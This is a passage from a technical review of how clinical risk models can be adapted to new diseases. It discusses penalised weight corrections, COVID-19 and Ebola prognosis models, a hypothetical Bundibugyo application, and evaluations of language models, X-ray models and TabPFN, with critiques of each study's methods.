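where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The team fits a and b to the new patients. If b is 1, only the intercept changes. Otherwise b also scales the model's sum, like the shrinkage factor in the sample-size calculations. A slope far below 1 means that the old predictors distinguish the new patients less sharply than the model assumed, and a negative slope means that the model ranks them backwards. But small samples give unreliable slopes. A team with 100 patients should probably leave b at 1.

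Changing individual weights takes more data still. To limit the damage from a small sample, the team can let the weights move but charge a price for every move:

new weights = source weights + δ

Here δ is a list of corrections, one for each predictor, and the team chooses the δ that minimises

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ Σ |δⱼ|

where y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, p is the risk under the new weights, and λ sets the price. The first part is small when the predictions fit the new patients, and the second is small when the new weights are close to the old ones. If λ is very large, every correction is zero and the old model survives intact. If λ is zero, the team is fitting a new model and the source data no longer matter.

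With a penalty on the squares of the corrections, (λ/2) Σ δⱼ², the correction to a single weight is roughly d × I/(I + λ). Here d is the gap between the old weight and the weight estimated from the new patients alone, and I is 1 divided by the square of that estimate's standard error. As data accumulate, I grows and the correction approaches d. Suppose the old model gives bleeding a weight of 1.0, while the estimate from the few new patients who bled is 2.4, with a standard error of 1. With λ at 5, the correction is 1.4 × 1/6, or 0.23, and the new weight is 1.23. Ten times as many patients would raise I to 10, the correction to 0.93 and the weight to 1.93.

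Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, tried this method on American intensive-care records. They divided 50,380 patients into 17 groups by diagnosis, trained a source model on all the groups together, and then fitted a penalised correction for each group. The smallest group they report in detail, labelled ARF (probably acute renal failure), had 954 patients, of whom 75 died. These are the AUROCs of the regression models:

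| Group | Deaths | Trained on the group alone | Source model | Source model plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF | 75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Stroke | 514 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Cardiac arrest | 973 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 1,363 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Borrowing from other diagnoses helped most in the smallest group, but the correction barely improved the ranking. It may have hurt performance in the ARF group, where the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.44 to 0.35 and varied widely between test groups. This measure reflects the share of flagged patients who die.

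The predicted risks became more accurate in most groups. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the penalised correction, because Xu and colleagues recalibrated the corrected models within each diagnosis but recalibrated the source model only on all patients together. Adjusting the source model's intercept and slope for each diagnosis might have done nearly as well. The source data also included training patients from the target group, whereas source data for a new disease would contain no such patients.

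They then simulated a harder case with 200 target patients and 1,800 source patients, in which two of the five useful predictors had opposite effects in the two populations. The correction clearly improved the ranking when the other three predictors were weak, but when those three were strong, the source model was already close to the best possible.

### Old pneumonia records and COVID-19

Sang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning From Past Respiratory Infections to Predict COVID-19 Outcomes*, trained models entirely on patients with other diseases. They used data from 16,509 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals between 2008 and July 2019 with influenza, pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. They made 15 training sets, one for each combination of influenza and three kinds of pneumonia (viral, bacterial and unspecified), plus a separate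 set of ARDS patients, and tried four algorithms on each. They tested the models on 159 COVID-19 patients admitted between March and July 2020.

The best model for predicting who would need a ventilator within 48 hours reached an AUROC of 0.826. It was trained on the viral pneumonia group, the smallest, in which 95 of 681 patients had needed a ventilator. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, it gave a correctly timed warning for only 7 of the 24 COVID-19 patients who went on a ventilator. The best model for predicting death was trained on data from influenza and all three kinds of pneumonia, and reached an AUROC of 0.928.

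The second figure is uncertain because the reported error counts imply nine deaths among the 159 patients, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1. Sang and colleagues also chose the training set by its performance on the COVID-19 patients, and the 16 candidates' scores ranged from 0.687 to 0.928. Picking the highest of 16 noisy results exaggerates performance, and a hospital in March 2020 could not have chosen this way because it had no COVID-19 outcomes. The predicted risks were also too low overall, and the study did not compare the models with age or oxygen saturation alone.

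Even so, 0.826 for ventilation is respectable for a model trained without data from any COVID-19 patient, and the model would have been available when the first one arrived.

### Fine-tuning a network on 375 patients

*DistCare*, by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2021), reuses only part of a neural network, because data on a new disease rarely include the same measurements as data on the old one. The source data were a public collection covering 40,336 American intensive-care patients, with 34 measurements each, taken over time and labelled for sepsis. The main target data came from 375 COVID-19 patients treated at Tongji Hospital in China in January and February 2020, of whom 174 died. These patients had 74 measurements, only 18 of which also appeared in the American data.

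The training has three stages:

1. A "teacher" network learns to predict sepsis from all 34 source measurements. A separate small network reads the history of each measurement, and another layer combines what they produce into a summary of the patient.
2. A "student" network sees only the 18 shared measurements. It learns to predict sepsis and, at the same time, to reproduce the teacher's summary of each patient. This imitation is called distillation, and it passes on some of what the teacher learned from the other 16 measurements.
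3. The small networks for the 18 shared measurements move into a new model for COVID-19. The rest of that model starts from random values, and the whole model then trains on the COVID-19 patients.

The model predicted a score from 0 to 70. For survivors, the score was the number of days until discharge. For patients who died, it was 70 minus the number of days until death, so a high score meant that death was near. The table gives the typical error in points, calculated here as the square root of the published mean squared error.

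| Model | Transfer | Tongji | HM Hospitals, Spain (1,891 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DistCare* | Yes | 14.1 | 16.9 |
| *DistCare* without the teacher | Yes | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| ConCare, a similar network | No | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| GRU, a plain network | No | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| AMT | Yes | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| AttBiGRU | Yes | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| TimeNet | Yes | 19.7 | 21.2 |

With all the data, the teacher contributed very little, and the gain over ConCare was smaller than the variation between test groups. *CovidCare* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, had found an equally small gain on the Tongji data, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.779.

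The results were different when data were scarce. After training on only a tenth of the Tongji data, *DistCare* had a typical error of 18.3 points and ConCare 22.2. A hospital in the first weeks of an outbreak would have similarly little data, but an error of 18 points on a 70-point scale is too large to guide the care of an individual patient. The study compared *DistCare* only with neural networks, so it cannot show whether any of these models beat a regression on age and a few blood tests.

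A team with no patient records from the target population can still fine-tune a network if somebody has published a regression for that population. Wei, Hoodbhoy and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations*, tested this on complications of pregnancy and birth in Africa and Asia. They trained a network on one continent, used regression weights from the other to calculate a risk for every source patient, and then retrained the network to match those risks instead of the real outcomes. This improved prediction in every scenario they tried. The setting was favourable because both continents had followed the same study protocol and the weights came from the study's own records of the target region. In an outbreak, the method would need somebody to publish a sound regression early, and a table of symptom frequencies would not be enough.

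### Ebola models in a second outbreak

Ebola shows what happens when a model moves between outbreaks of the same virus. An early set of models, by Colubri, Silver and colleagues (2016), in *Transforming Clinical Data into Actionable Prognosis Models*, came from 106 patients at one hospital in Sierra Leone, Kenema. A larger study, Colubri, Hartley and colleagues (2019), in *Machine-learning Prognostic Models from the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak*, used 470 patients from five treatment centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and kept the Kenema patients for testing. A further 158 patients from a centre run by the aid organisation GOAL made a second test group. These are the AUROCs:

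| Model | Five centres, internal validation | GOAL | Kenema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and Ct | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Age, Ct, temperature, four symptoms and days since onset | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Symptoms only | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Ranking held up in both places, and age and Ct did as well as the longer list of variables. The Kenema results are less certain because 78% of the data there were missing and only 58 patients had a viral load measurement.

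The predicted risks transferred less well. They were too low at Kenema, where 73% of patients died compared with 58% in the training data, and slightly too high at the GOAL centre, where 60% died. Shifting the intercept to reflect the difference in death rate between the training data and each site would have moved the Kenema risks in the right direction, but it would have slightly raised the GOAL risks, which were already too high.

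The Ct values were also hard to compare between sites. They averaged 27.7 in the Liberian centres and 21.8 in the Sierra Leonean ones. A value three cycles lower means about ten times as much virus, so if the numbers were comparable, the Sierra Leonean patients would have had nearly a hundred times as much virus in their blood. The laboratories used different tests, which probably explains part of the gap. Colubri and colleagues therefore subtracted each site's average and divided by its standard deviation. But if one site did receive sicker patients, this adjustment hides the difference, and a new centre can't calculate its average until it has treated several dozen people.

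The study also tested a rating that needs no laboratory, for which experienced clinicians in Sierra Leone had scored patients from 0 (cured) to 5 (very sick, needing intravenous fluids and a lot of help). A model using age, temperature and this rating reached 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the symptom checklist, although the two figures come from partly different patients. A new centre could use the rating from its first day if its staff had enough experience with Ebola to score patients this way.

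Children need their own model because the youngest die most often. Genisca, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing, validating, and updating machine learning models to predict survival in children*, built one called EPiC from 579 patients under 18 in West Africa, 234 of whom died. It uses age, Ct, bleeding, diarrhoea, breathing difficulty and trouble swallowing. They tested it on 74 children from the treatment centre in Mangina, in the DRC, 22 of whom died. The AUROC was 0.77 in West Africa and 0.76 (interval 0.64 to 0.88) in the DRC. The age-and-Ct model of Colubri and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.77 on the same Congolese children, so adding symptoms improved calibration but not ranking.

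The Congolese children were younger than the West African children (median age 5 years against 10) and had more virus (median Ct 19.3 against 25.1), both of which should have raised their death rate. But 30% died, compared with 40% in West Africa, and EPiC overestimated the risk by about ten percentage points on average. Better care is a plausible reason, and none of the model's bedside measurements could have captured it. Differences between laboratories may also have contributed. When Genisca and colleagues standardised Ct by site, the AUROC in the DRC fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

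They then updated the model with blood tests that only the Congolese centre had. Adding AST, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver and muscle, raised the AUROC to 0.90, and adding a second enzyme as well raised it to 0.95. But only 29 children had an AST result, and only 23 had both. The researchers had chosen the enzymes because they tracked death in these children, then fitted and scored the updated models on the same children. Given how small samples affected the models in the pre-eclampsia simulation, the 0.95 is best treated as a reason to measure AST in the next outbreak. EPiC also leaves out children who died on the day they arrived, so it does not apply to the sickest.

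### When borrowing makes a model worse

Negative transfer occurs when a borrowed model does worse than one built without the source data. In the *DistCare* comparison, three of the pretrained networks, AMT, AttBiGRU and TimeNet, had larger errors at both hospitals than a plain network trained without the source data. TimeNet had been pretrained on general, non-medical time series, which may be why it did worst. The networks also differed in design, so transfer may not explain the whole gap. After training on only a tenth of the Tongji data, however, AMT had a smaller error than ConCare (21.1 points against 22.2), so the same pretrained model can help a team with 40 patients and hurt one with 400.

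One obvious reason a model can fail in a new population is that a predictor changes its meaning. In the West African data, headache was more common among children who survived (60%) than among those who died (42%). Toddlers died most often and cannot report a headache, so a recorded headache was partly a sign that a child was old enough to talk. A model that used headache as a predictor would have wrongly predicted better survival for adults who had one. EPiC's selection procedure dropped headache, but a less careful team, or one with less data, might have kept it.

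To detect negative transfer, a team should compare at least three models on the same new patients: the source model with an adjusted intercept, the adapted model, and a model trained on the new patients alone. The comparison should also include a single predictor, such as age. Cross-validation keeps the comparison fair if the team repeats the adaptation within each round. If the model trained on the new patients alone performs best, using the source model is making predictions worse. Large corrections to many weights and a calibration slope near zero are also warning signs.

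Comparing sources requires outcomes, and the team has few of them. With 74 children, EPiC's interval was 0.24 wide, so a loss of 0.05 from a badly chosen source could easily have gone unnoticed. Early in an outbreak, the team has to choose one source mostly on clinical grounds, before seeing any results, and then use its few outcomes to check that choice instead of trying 16 sources and keeping the best.

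Statistical methods can help later. Some compare whole source datasets with the target and drop those that differ too much. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching*, argue that this discards a lot of data when there are only a few sources and each is a large hospital. They instead sort patients from every hospital into groups with similar underlying health and borrow information within each group, so a hospital with an unusual mix of patients can still contribute. In simulations, this performed better than dropping whole sources. The method assumes that hospitals differ mainly in their mix of patients and that all recorded the same variables, but the second assumption rarely holds in an emergency.

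### Choosing the source disease

When choosing a related disease to adapt a model from, it is sensible to start with one that affects the same organ. For predicting which COVID-19 patients would need a ventilator, 681 cases of viral pneumonia were a better source of training data than 10,308 cases of unspecified pneumonia. Similarity to the new disease may therefore matter more than the number of cases, though this comparison is based on only 24 ventilated patients.

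The speed of the illness also matters. The Stanford patients with COVID-19 who needed a ventilator went on one after 2.9 days on average, compared with 4.1 days for the earlier patients. A doctor reviewed the 17 patients the model had missed and found that six had deteriorated in less than 24 hours. The model had learned to look for slower warning signs two days ahead, so it had little chance of identifying those six.

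The meaning of an outcome depends on the care setting. Whether a patient goes on a ventilator depends on the condition of their lungs, whether a machine is free, and whether they consent. Death is less ambiguous, but its frequency depends on treatment, as it did among the Congolese children.

Differences in what was measured and recorded are the easiest to check but are perhaps easily overlooked. In the Stanford records, 16% of the earlier patients had a cough noted on admission, compared with 73% of those with COVID-19. People with pneumonia usually cough, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in what staff wrote down. Lactate dehydrogenase was missing for 84% of the earlier patients and 35% of the COVID-19 patients. The researchers entered −1 for missing values, so their models could use the absence of a test as information about the patient. The meaning of a missing test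 changed when doctors began ordering the test routinely.

### From Zaire to Bundibugyo

For Bundibugyo, the nearest candidates look like this:

| | Ebola (Zaire), West Africa, 2014–16 | Ebola (Zaire), Mangina, DRC, 2018–20 | Intensive care, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 470 of all ages; 579 children | 310 adults; 74 children | 40,336 |
| Illness | Closely related virus | Closely related virus | Many causes |
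| Care | Emergency treatment centres | Emergency treatment centre in North Kivu | Hourly monitoring, ventilators |
| Viral load | Yes, on several laboratory scales | Yes | No |
| Blood chemistry | Not in the published models | For a minority | Yes |
| Main weakness | Inconsistent Ct values, older care | Few patients | A different disease in a different setting |

The Mangina data are the closest match in place and care, but the West African data are larger. Both datasets have models ready for use. However, the models that Bearnot and colleagues built from the Mangina adults have been validated only internally, as has the model in *Bayesian predictive model of Ebola fatality* (Kebela, Kimpanga and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from the same epidemic.

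These models have been tested only on patients infected with the Zaire species, so their accuracy for Bundibugyo is uncertain. They may still work, since the two viruses cause similar symptoms and doctors manage them in much the same way. The care guidelines that WHO (2026) issued in June cover all Ebola and Marburg viruses together. Age and the amount of virus are also such general predictors that they probably have some value for Bundibugyo.

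Other tools made for the Zaire species give reason to doubt that EPiC will transfer to Bundibugyo. The test in Bunia missed the virus altogether. The only licensed Ebola vaccine has uncertain efficacy against Bundibugyo, according to Shroff (2026) in *Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak surpasses 5,700 cases without a validated vaccine*, and WHO recommends it only within research protocols. These failures are weak evidence about prognosis in general, because vaccines and tests depend on the fine structure of the virus in a way that a patient's age does not. They do matter for Ct, because EPiC learned from tests that copy one gene of the Zaire virus, and a Bundibugyo test copies a different sequence, perhaps with a different efficiency. A Ct of 22 may therefore not mean the same amount of virus on both tests.

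Adjusting the intercept can fix part of this problem. If the Bundibugyo test always reads three cycles higher for the same amount of virus, every patient's sum is off by three times the Ct weight, and a new intercept removes the error completely. If readings differ between laboratories, as in West Africa, each laboratory needs its own intercept. If viral load matters less in this species, only a new Ct weight will correct the error.

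Diagnostic models are harder to adapt because they have to distinguish Ebola from the region's other fevers. *Risk Prediction Score for Pediatric Patients with Suspected Ebola Virus Disease* applied a West African score to 1,336 Congolese children with suspected Ebola, 84 of whom were infected. Fever, breathlessness and muscle pain had been more common among the West African children, while stomach and bowel symptoms were more common in the DRC. The symptoms available to the score therefore differed greatly between the two groups, even though the virus was the same.

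A test on Bundibugyo patients would need only the age, Ct, laboratory name and 30-day outcome of each confirmed patient. The treatment trial had enrolled about 250 patients by late August. If half of them died, a test on that many patients would give an interval of 0.69 to 0.81 around an AUROC of 0.75 and estimate the average risk to within about six percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether the age-and-Ct model still ranks patients usefully and to make a first correction to its intercept, at least for patients like those who join a trial. Without the results of such a test, a centre in Ituri could reasonably use age and Ct to decide whom to check first, but it should not show its doctors the model's predicted risks.

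## Using large pretrained models and synthetic data

The Ebola models depended on records of several hundred patients from earlier outbreaks, and many new diseases have no close relative with such records. Another starting point is a large pretrained model (or foundation model), trained on broad data such as general text, X-rays of many diseases or simulated tables. A hospital can apply it with a few cases of the new disease (few-shot use) or with none (zero-shot use).

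| Approach | What the hospital supplies | What changes inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | A case definition or question, and the patient's record | Nothing |
| Prompting with examples | The same, plus a few worked cases | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning an image model | Labelled images, sometimes only a few of each kind | All of its weights or a small part |
| Using a tabular model such as TabPFN | A table of past patients with their outcomes | Nothing |

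### Searching notes for a case definition

In the most modest use of a language model, staff define a suspected case and the model searches free-text notes for patients who fit the definition. This depends little on what the model has learned about the disease. *Generative AI Uncovers Undetected Bird Flu Exposure Risks in Maryland Emergency Departments* (Kotz, 2025) describes a test with H5N1 avian influenza, which was then spreading among American cattle and poultry. University of Maryland researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo, since replaced by newer models, on notes from 13,494 emergency visits in 2024 by adults with a respiratory illness or conjunctivitis.

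The model flagged 76 notes that mentioned a risky exposure, such as work as a butcher or on a livestock farm. Doctors had usually noted the patient's job in passing, without suspecting bird flu. Staff reviewed the flagged notes and confirmed that 14 patients had recent contact with animals known to carry the virus. The search took 26 minutes of staff time and cost three cents a note, or about $400 in all.

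Nobody had tested those 14 patients for H5N1, so the study found exposures but could not show whether any of the patients were infected. It is also hard to say how many exposures the model missed. In notes from 2022 and 2023, 90% of those it flagged mentioned contact with an animal, as did 2% of those it did not flag. If the same 2% applied to the 2024 notes, the model would have missed about 270 mentions of animals, though many would be of dogs and cats. It also cannot find an exposure that the doctor never wrote down.

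A simple keyword search could confuse a note that says a patient denies contact with birds with one that confirms it, because both mention birds. Peterson, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Animal Exposures from Clinical Documents Using Large Language Models*, therefore labelled mentions of animals in American veterans' clinical notes as affirmed or denied. Some of the notes came from early COVID-19 and mpox cases.

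Language models can also extract predictors from clinical notes for use in an ordinary model. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* tests this on emergency patients with abdominal pain, using prompts that define each sign and list the allowed answers. Under the nausea prompt, the model must ignore vomiting and answer "no" if the note does not mention nausea. The second rule is risky in an outbreak because hurried doctors leave things out of their notes, and the model would record those missing symptoms as absent. Another of the study's prompts allows "not reported", which is safer. For a Bundibugyo centre with a backlog of handwritten notes, extraction may be the best immediate use of a language model. Staff can check a sample of the results against the originals in an afternoon.

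### Predicting death from laboratory values

Asking a language model who will die is more ambitious. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction*, gave GPT-4 the records of 217 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, 100 of whom had died. It made one prediction per patient from up to 73 laboratory measurements, plus age and sex. The researchers improved the prompt in steps:

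1. They listed the successive values of each measurement and asked for the likelihood of death. The AUROC was 0.62.
2. They filled each gap with the patient's last known value, which raised it to 0.74.
3. They added the unit and normal range of every measurement, which raised it to 0.88. Without them, GPT-4 had given no usable prediction for about 70% of patients, and with them the share fell to 5%.
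4. They added two invented patients with model answers, which raised it to 0.94.

The last step overstates performance because the researchers compared prompts on the same patients they used for the final score. The AUROC was 0.88 with no invented patients in the prompt, 0.92 with one, 0.94 with two and 0.89 with three. A hospital with no outcome data yet could not have known that two would work best.

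The same group extended the comparison in *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which they updated in 2025 with newer models. Both studies also used intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. These are the AUROCs for death:

| Model | Wuhan, COVID-19 | Boston, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| First study: GPT-4, best prompt | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| First study: XGBoost (boosted trees) trained on 10 patients | 0.85 | 0.53 |
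| Update: GPT-4o, better of two prompts | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Update: best conventional model trained on 10 patients | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Update: best conventional model, full training data | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In Boston, GPT-4o did better than any model trained on ten patients and worse than the best ones trained on the full data. In Wuhan, it did worse than a conventional model trained on five patients who died and five who survived. This should arouse suspicion about the Wuhan data. The prediction used every measurement from the patient's stay, so for many patients the last values probably came from shortly before death or discharge, and doctors making decisions at admission do not have those values. Yan's model, developed on data from the same hospital, reached only 0.58 at admission in London.

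A model trained on only ten patients is also a weak and unstable baseline. XGBoost trained on ten Wuhan patients scored 0.85 in the first study and 0.63 in the update. Neither study compared the language models with predictions based on age alone.

The studies also did not check calibration, and there are signs that it would be poor. GPT-4's predicted risks of death had much the same distribution whether researchers asked about death by discharge, within one month of discharge or within six months. GPT-4o's estimates of length of stay in Wuhan were off by about 15 days on average, compared with about four days for a model trained on ten patients. Doctors should therefore use a language model's probabilities at most to rank patients by risk until someone has compared those probabilities with outcomes.

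The update also found AUROCs of up to 0.98 when the models used clinical notes to predict death among Boston patients. But the public collection of those notes consists of discharge summaries and X-ray and scan reports, and a discharge summary, written at the end of a stay, can reveal whether the patient died.

### What GPT-4 had already learned about COVID-19

Zhu and colleagues used the Wuhan patients to represent an emerging disease without labelled data. By 2024, however, COVID-19 was one of the best-described diseases in the world. GPT-4's training text ran to at least September 2021 and so included many articles on which blood results predict death from COVID-19. One of those articles presented the Wuhan dataset and named the three measurements that best separated patients who died from survivors. The data had also been on a public website since 2020. The score of 0.94 may therefore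 reflect general medical reasoning, published knowledge of COVID-19 or memorization of some of the test data, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

How much this matters depends on the disease. A hospital that uses a language model for COVID-19 today benefits from everything published about it, and evaluating the model on COVID-19 misleads only when somebody takes the result as evidence about an unknown disease. Bundibugyo is an intermediate case. Before 2026, the clinical literature on it covered few patients, while thousands of articles covered the Zaire species. A model trained on that text could easily apply facts about Zaire to Bundibugyo, for example by treating a negative result from the diagnostic test in Bunia as proof that a patient did not have Ebola.

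One fairer design uses records dated after the model's training cutoff. Researchers need to know the cutoff date, keep the model version fixed and switch off web search. This rules out memorised records, but the disease is new to the model only if nobody had described it before the cutoff.

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally comes close to this design. It contains 200 artificial cases of fever, based on totals from 1,200 visits to 19 primary health centres in Nigeria's Oyo State in April 2026. All six models tested were released before then, so their training data could not have included these cases. But the test doesn't show how the models would handle a new disease, because the diseases it covers (malaria, typhoid, meningitis, sepsis and pneumonia) are in any medical textbook. Each model had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment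 at the centre. The table includes, for comparison, a rule that refers everyone immediately.

| Model or rule | Correct triage level | "Safety score" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% | 100% |
| Refer everyone immediately | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1% | 100% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% | 100% |

The safety score is the share of the 100 emergency cases that a model did not send home. It counts unreadable answers as safe, so two models with almost no correct answers scored 100%. Those two wrote paragraphs of reasoning instead of the required label, and a length limit may have cut off their answers. Two of the other models did worse than a rule of referring everyone, though that rule would overwhelm the hospitals. The study did not report how often the models referred patients who could have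 stayed.

A single author, rather than a panel of doctors, assigned the correct answers. That author also founded a triage product that runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that ranked first. The paper concludes that systems with built-in WHO guidelines beat general models, but the results do not support this because all six models received the same prompt. Newer versions have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may score higher or lower.

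A stricter design excludes data about the disease from training. For example, a developer could train a language model only on text from before December 2019 and test it on the first COVID-19 patients. Filtering text collected later is harder, because deleting every page that contains the word "COVID" would still leave pages about a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan. Training a large language model from scratch for one test is also expensive.

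The 2026 outbreak allows an easier test. A model whose training text ends before 24 April 2026 has no information about the outbreak. Researchers could run that model and its successor on the same Bundibugyo patients, and also on patients with a disease well covered in both models' training text. Suppose the older model scores 0.70 on Bundibugyo and 0.80 on malaria, and the newer one scores 0.80 and 0.83. The 0.03 gain on malaria roughly estimates general improvement, so the other 0.07 of the gain on Bundibugyo probably comes from reports about the outbreak. The researchers should store each prediction before the outcome is known, without showing it to doctors, and compare the model's predictions with those based on age and viral load. A precise result would take about 400 patients, as calculated earlier.

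No test of this kind appears to have been published yet. The opportunity may not last, because companies retire old versions and train each new one on more reports from the outbreak. Hospitals can avoid this problem by using models they can download and store. These models also let hospitals keep patient records on site, whereas Zhu and colleagues left one commercial model out of the Boston test for privacy reasons.

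### X-ray models and diseases outside their training images

Image models are easier to test on a disease withheld from training, because their developers know which images they used. Ark+ is a chest X-ray model from Arizona State University, trained on 704,363 X-rays from six public collections. Ma, Pang and colleagues explain in *Ark+* (2026) that developers had been unable to combine the collections because each uses its own list of findings. Ark+ learns from each collection in turn, in repeated cycles, with its original expert labels, so nobody has to translate them into a common list. Arizona State University's *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (2025) presents this use of expert labels as the main difference between Ark+ and models that learn from unlabelled images.

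The developers tested Ark+ on ten datasets and in eight situations, including rare conditions with only a few examples and diseases new to the model. According to Purdue University's *Researchers use Anvil to create AI model for medical image diagnosis*, Ark+ outperformed nine other pretrained models. Neither university gives scores for the few-example tests, so a hospital cannot tell from the claim of quick learning how many X-rays it would have to collect.

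Almost all the images in the six collections are from before 2020, so COVID-19 is a new disease for Ark+. Testing it on COVID-19 X-rays is therefore more informative than testing GPT-4 on COVID-19 records. However, one of the six collections is the American hospital archive that supplied the negative images in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset I. If a tester took the healthy X-rays from that archive and the COVID-19 ones from elsewhere, Ark+ could still succeed through a shortcut, by recognising images it was trained on.

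Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *Disease-informed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that models trained on pairs of images and text struggle with diseases absent from their training data, and that ordinary transfer learning does poorly when examples are scarce. They propose a new way to adapt the models with a few examples.

The main choice in fine-tuning is how much of the model to change. Retraining all the weights on 20 images risks overfitting. The other extreme is to freeze the network and train only a final layer on the summary it produces for each image. Low-rank adaptation lies between these two. A layer might contain a million weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Low-rank adaptation leaves these weights unchanged and adds the product of two smaller grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, so the hospital fits only 16,000 numbers for that layer.

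*Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares these methods on COVID-19 X-rays, including training sets of only 2, 4, 8 or 16 images for each outcome. One of its four datasets covers only 99 patients, 28 of whom needed intensive care. Results at this scale depend heavily on which images the researchers draw, so a fair comparison repeats the draw many times and reports the spread of results.

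Newer models have also caught up with Ark+. *Med-AR* (September 2026) compares ten models on 11 individual findings, including one labelled ARK, apparently from the same family. ARK scored highest on one finding, granulomas (small inflamed nodules), while the two versions of Med-AR led on six and another model, CheXFound, on four. The best model varies by finding, so a team choosing one for a new lung disease should test several on its own images.

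### Tables of patients and TabPFN

Most early outbreak data are tables of ages, symptoms and blood results. TabPFN is a neural network for such tables, and its developers train it without real patients:

1. A computer invents a rule that links some columns of a table to an outcome, and generates a table that follows the rule with some randomness.
2. It hides the outcomes of some rows, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the table.
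3. It repeats this with millions of tables, each with a different rule.

A hospital gives the network a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's data. The network returns that patient's risk in one pass, without any fitting. In effect, it has learned which kinds of rule are common in its invented tables and how much weight to give a pattern in a small table. It contains no information about COVID-19 or any other disease, so it avoids the contamination problem.

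*TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on an earlier version of TabPFN, lists many medical uses, such as classifying the outcomes of tuberculosis treatment, but this list is not evidence that the predicted risks are accurate. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested their accuracy in October 2026 by comparing the current version, TabPFN-3.5, and two rivals, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a logistic regression that penalises large weights. Ebrahim simulated the patients, so each patient's true risk was known, and published the rules for judging the results before the main run.

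The main part had 48 scenarios, with 200 to 3,000 training patients, of whom 3%, 10% or 30% had the outcome. TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to the regression in 44 scenarios, judged by how close predicted risks were to true risks. It was better in the four scenarios with 200 patients and a 3% outcome rate, where about six patients had the outcome. However, the margins for equivalence were so wide that in 12 scenarios even a perfect model would have counted as only equivalent.

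Training on more patients did not make any method consistently well calibrated. The table shows how often a model trained on 3,000 patients was well calibrated, meaning that its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to the true values.

| Model | Outcome in 3% | Outcome in 10% | Outcome in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |

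TabICLv2's developers had fixed one setting at a value that makes predictions more extreme, and this caused much of its weakness. With that setting at its neutral value, 62–71% of the models were well calibrated where the outcome occurred in 10% of patients. A hospital therefore needs to record the model's settings as well as its version.

The pretrained models looked better in 1,000 further scenarios that Ebrahim drew at random. They clearly beat the regression in 25% to 38% of them and were clearly worse in none. Most of the wins came with few patients and many predictors, which is fairly typical of early outbreak data. Six infected people among 200 is also a realistic starting point for a diagnostic model. A team with such data has good reason to try TabPFN alongside a penalised regression, but little reason to skip the sample-size calculation.

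None of the methods predicted risk accurately when the death rate changed. In data from a stroke trial, 80% of the training patients but only 55% of the new patients died or became dependent, and the predicted risks were wrong by 20 to 22 percentage points on average. Adjusting the intercept and slope using data from 500 local patients cut the error to about two points. With 100 patients the adjustment helped less, and in some simulations it made calibration worse.

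TabPFN can also serve as the final classifier for an image model. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), a frozen network converts each input into a row of numbers, and TabPFN classifies the rows using, for example, 100 labelled examples per class. TabPFN had the best average rank on two measures of how reliable the predicted probabilities are, but logistic regression was slightly more accurate.

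### Synthetic patients

Synthetic patients are artificial records that resemble real ones. The simplest generators work from summary statistics. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, used a program to assemble cases from each disease's age distribution, range of vital signs and frequency of symptom combinations. Other generators fit a statistical model or a neural network to individual records and sample new ones from it. A language model can also write patient records from a description, using what its training text contained about the disease.

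A team can send such records to a colleague in another country while the ethics committee considers the real file. Developers can load them into a new database before the first patient arrives and check how it handles errors such as a sample without a form or a death dated before admission. Because the person running a simulation sets the true risks, simulated patients also allow tests like Ebrahim's, which are impossible with real patients.

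The results still depend on how realistic the patient data are. The regression trained on 3,000 fully simulated patients had a calibration slope of 0.98 to 0.99. When Ebrahim kept the real characteristics of patients from a trauma trial and simulated only their outcomes, the slope fell to between 0.81 and 0.83.

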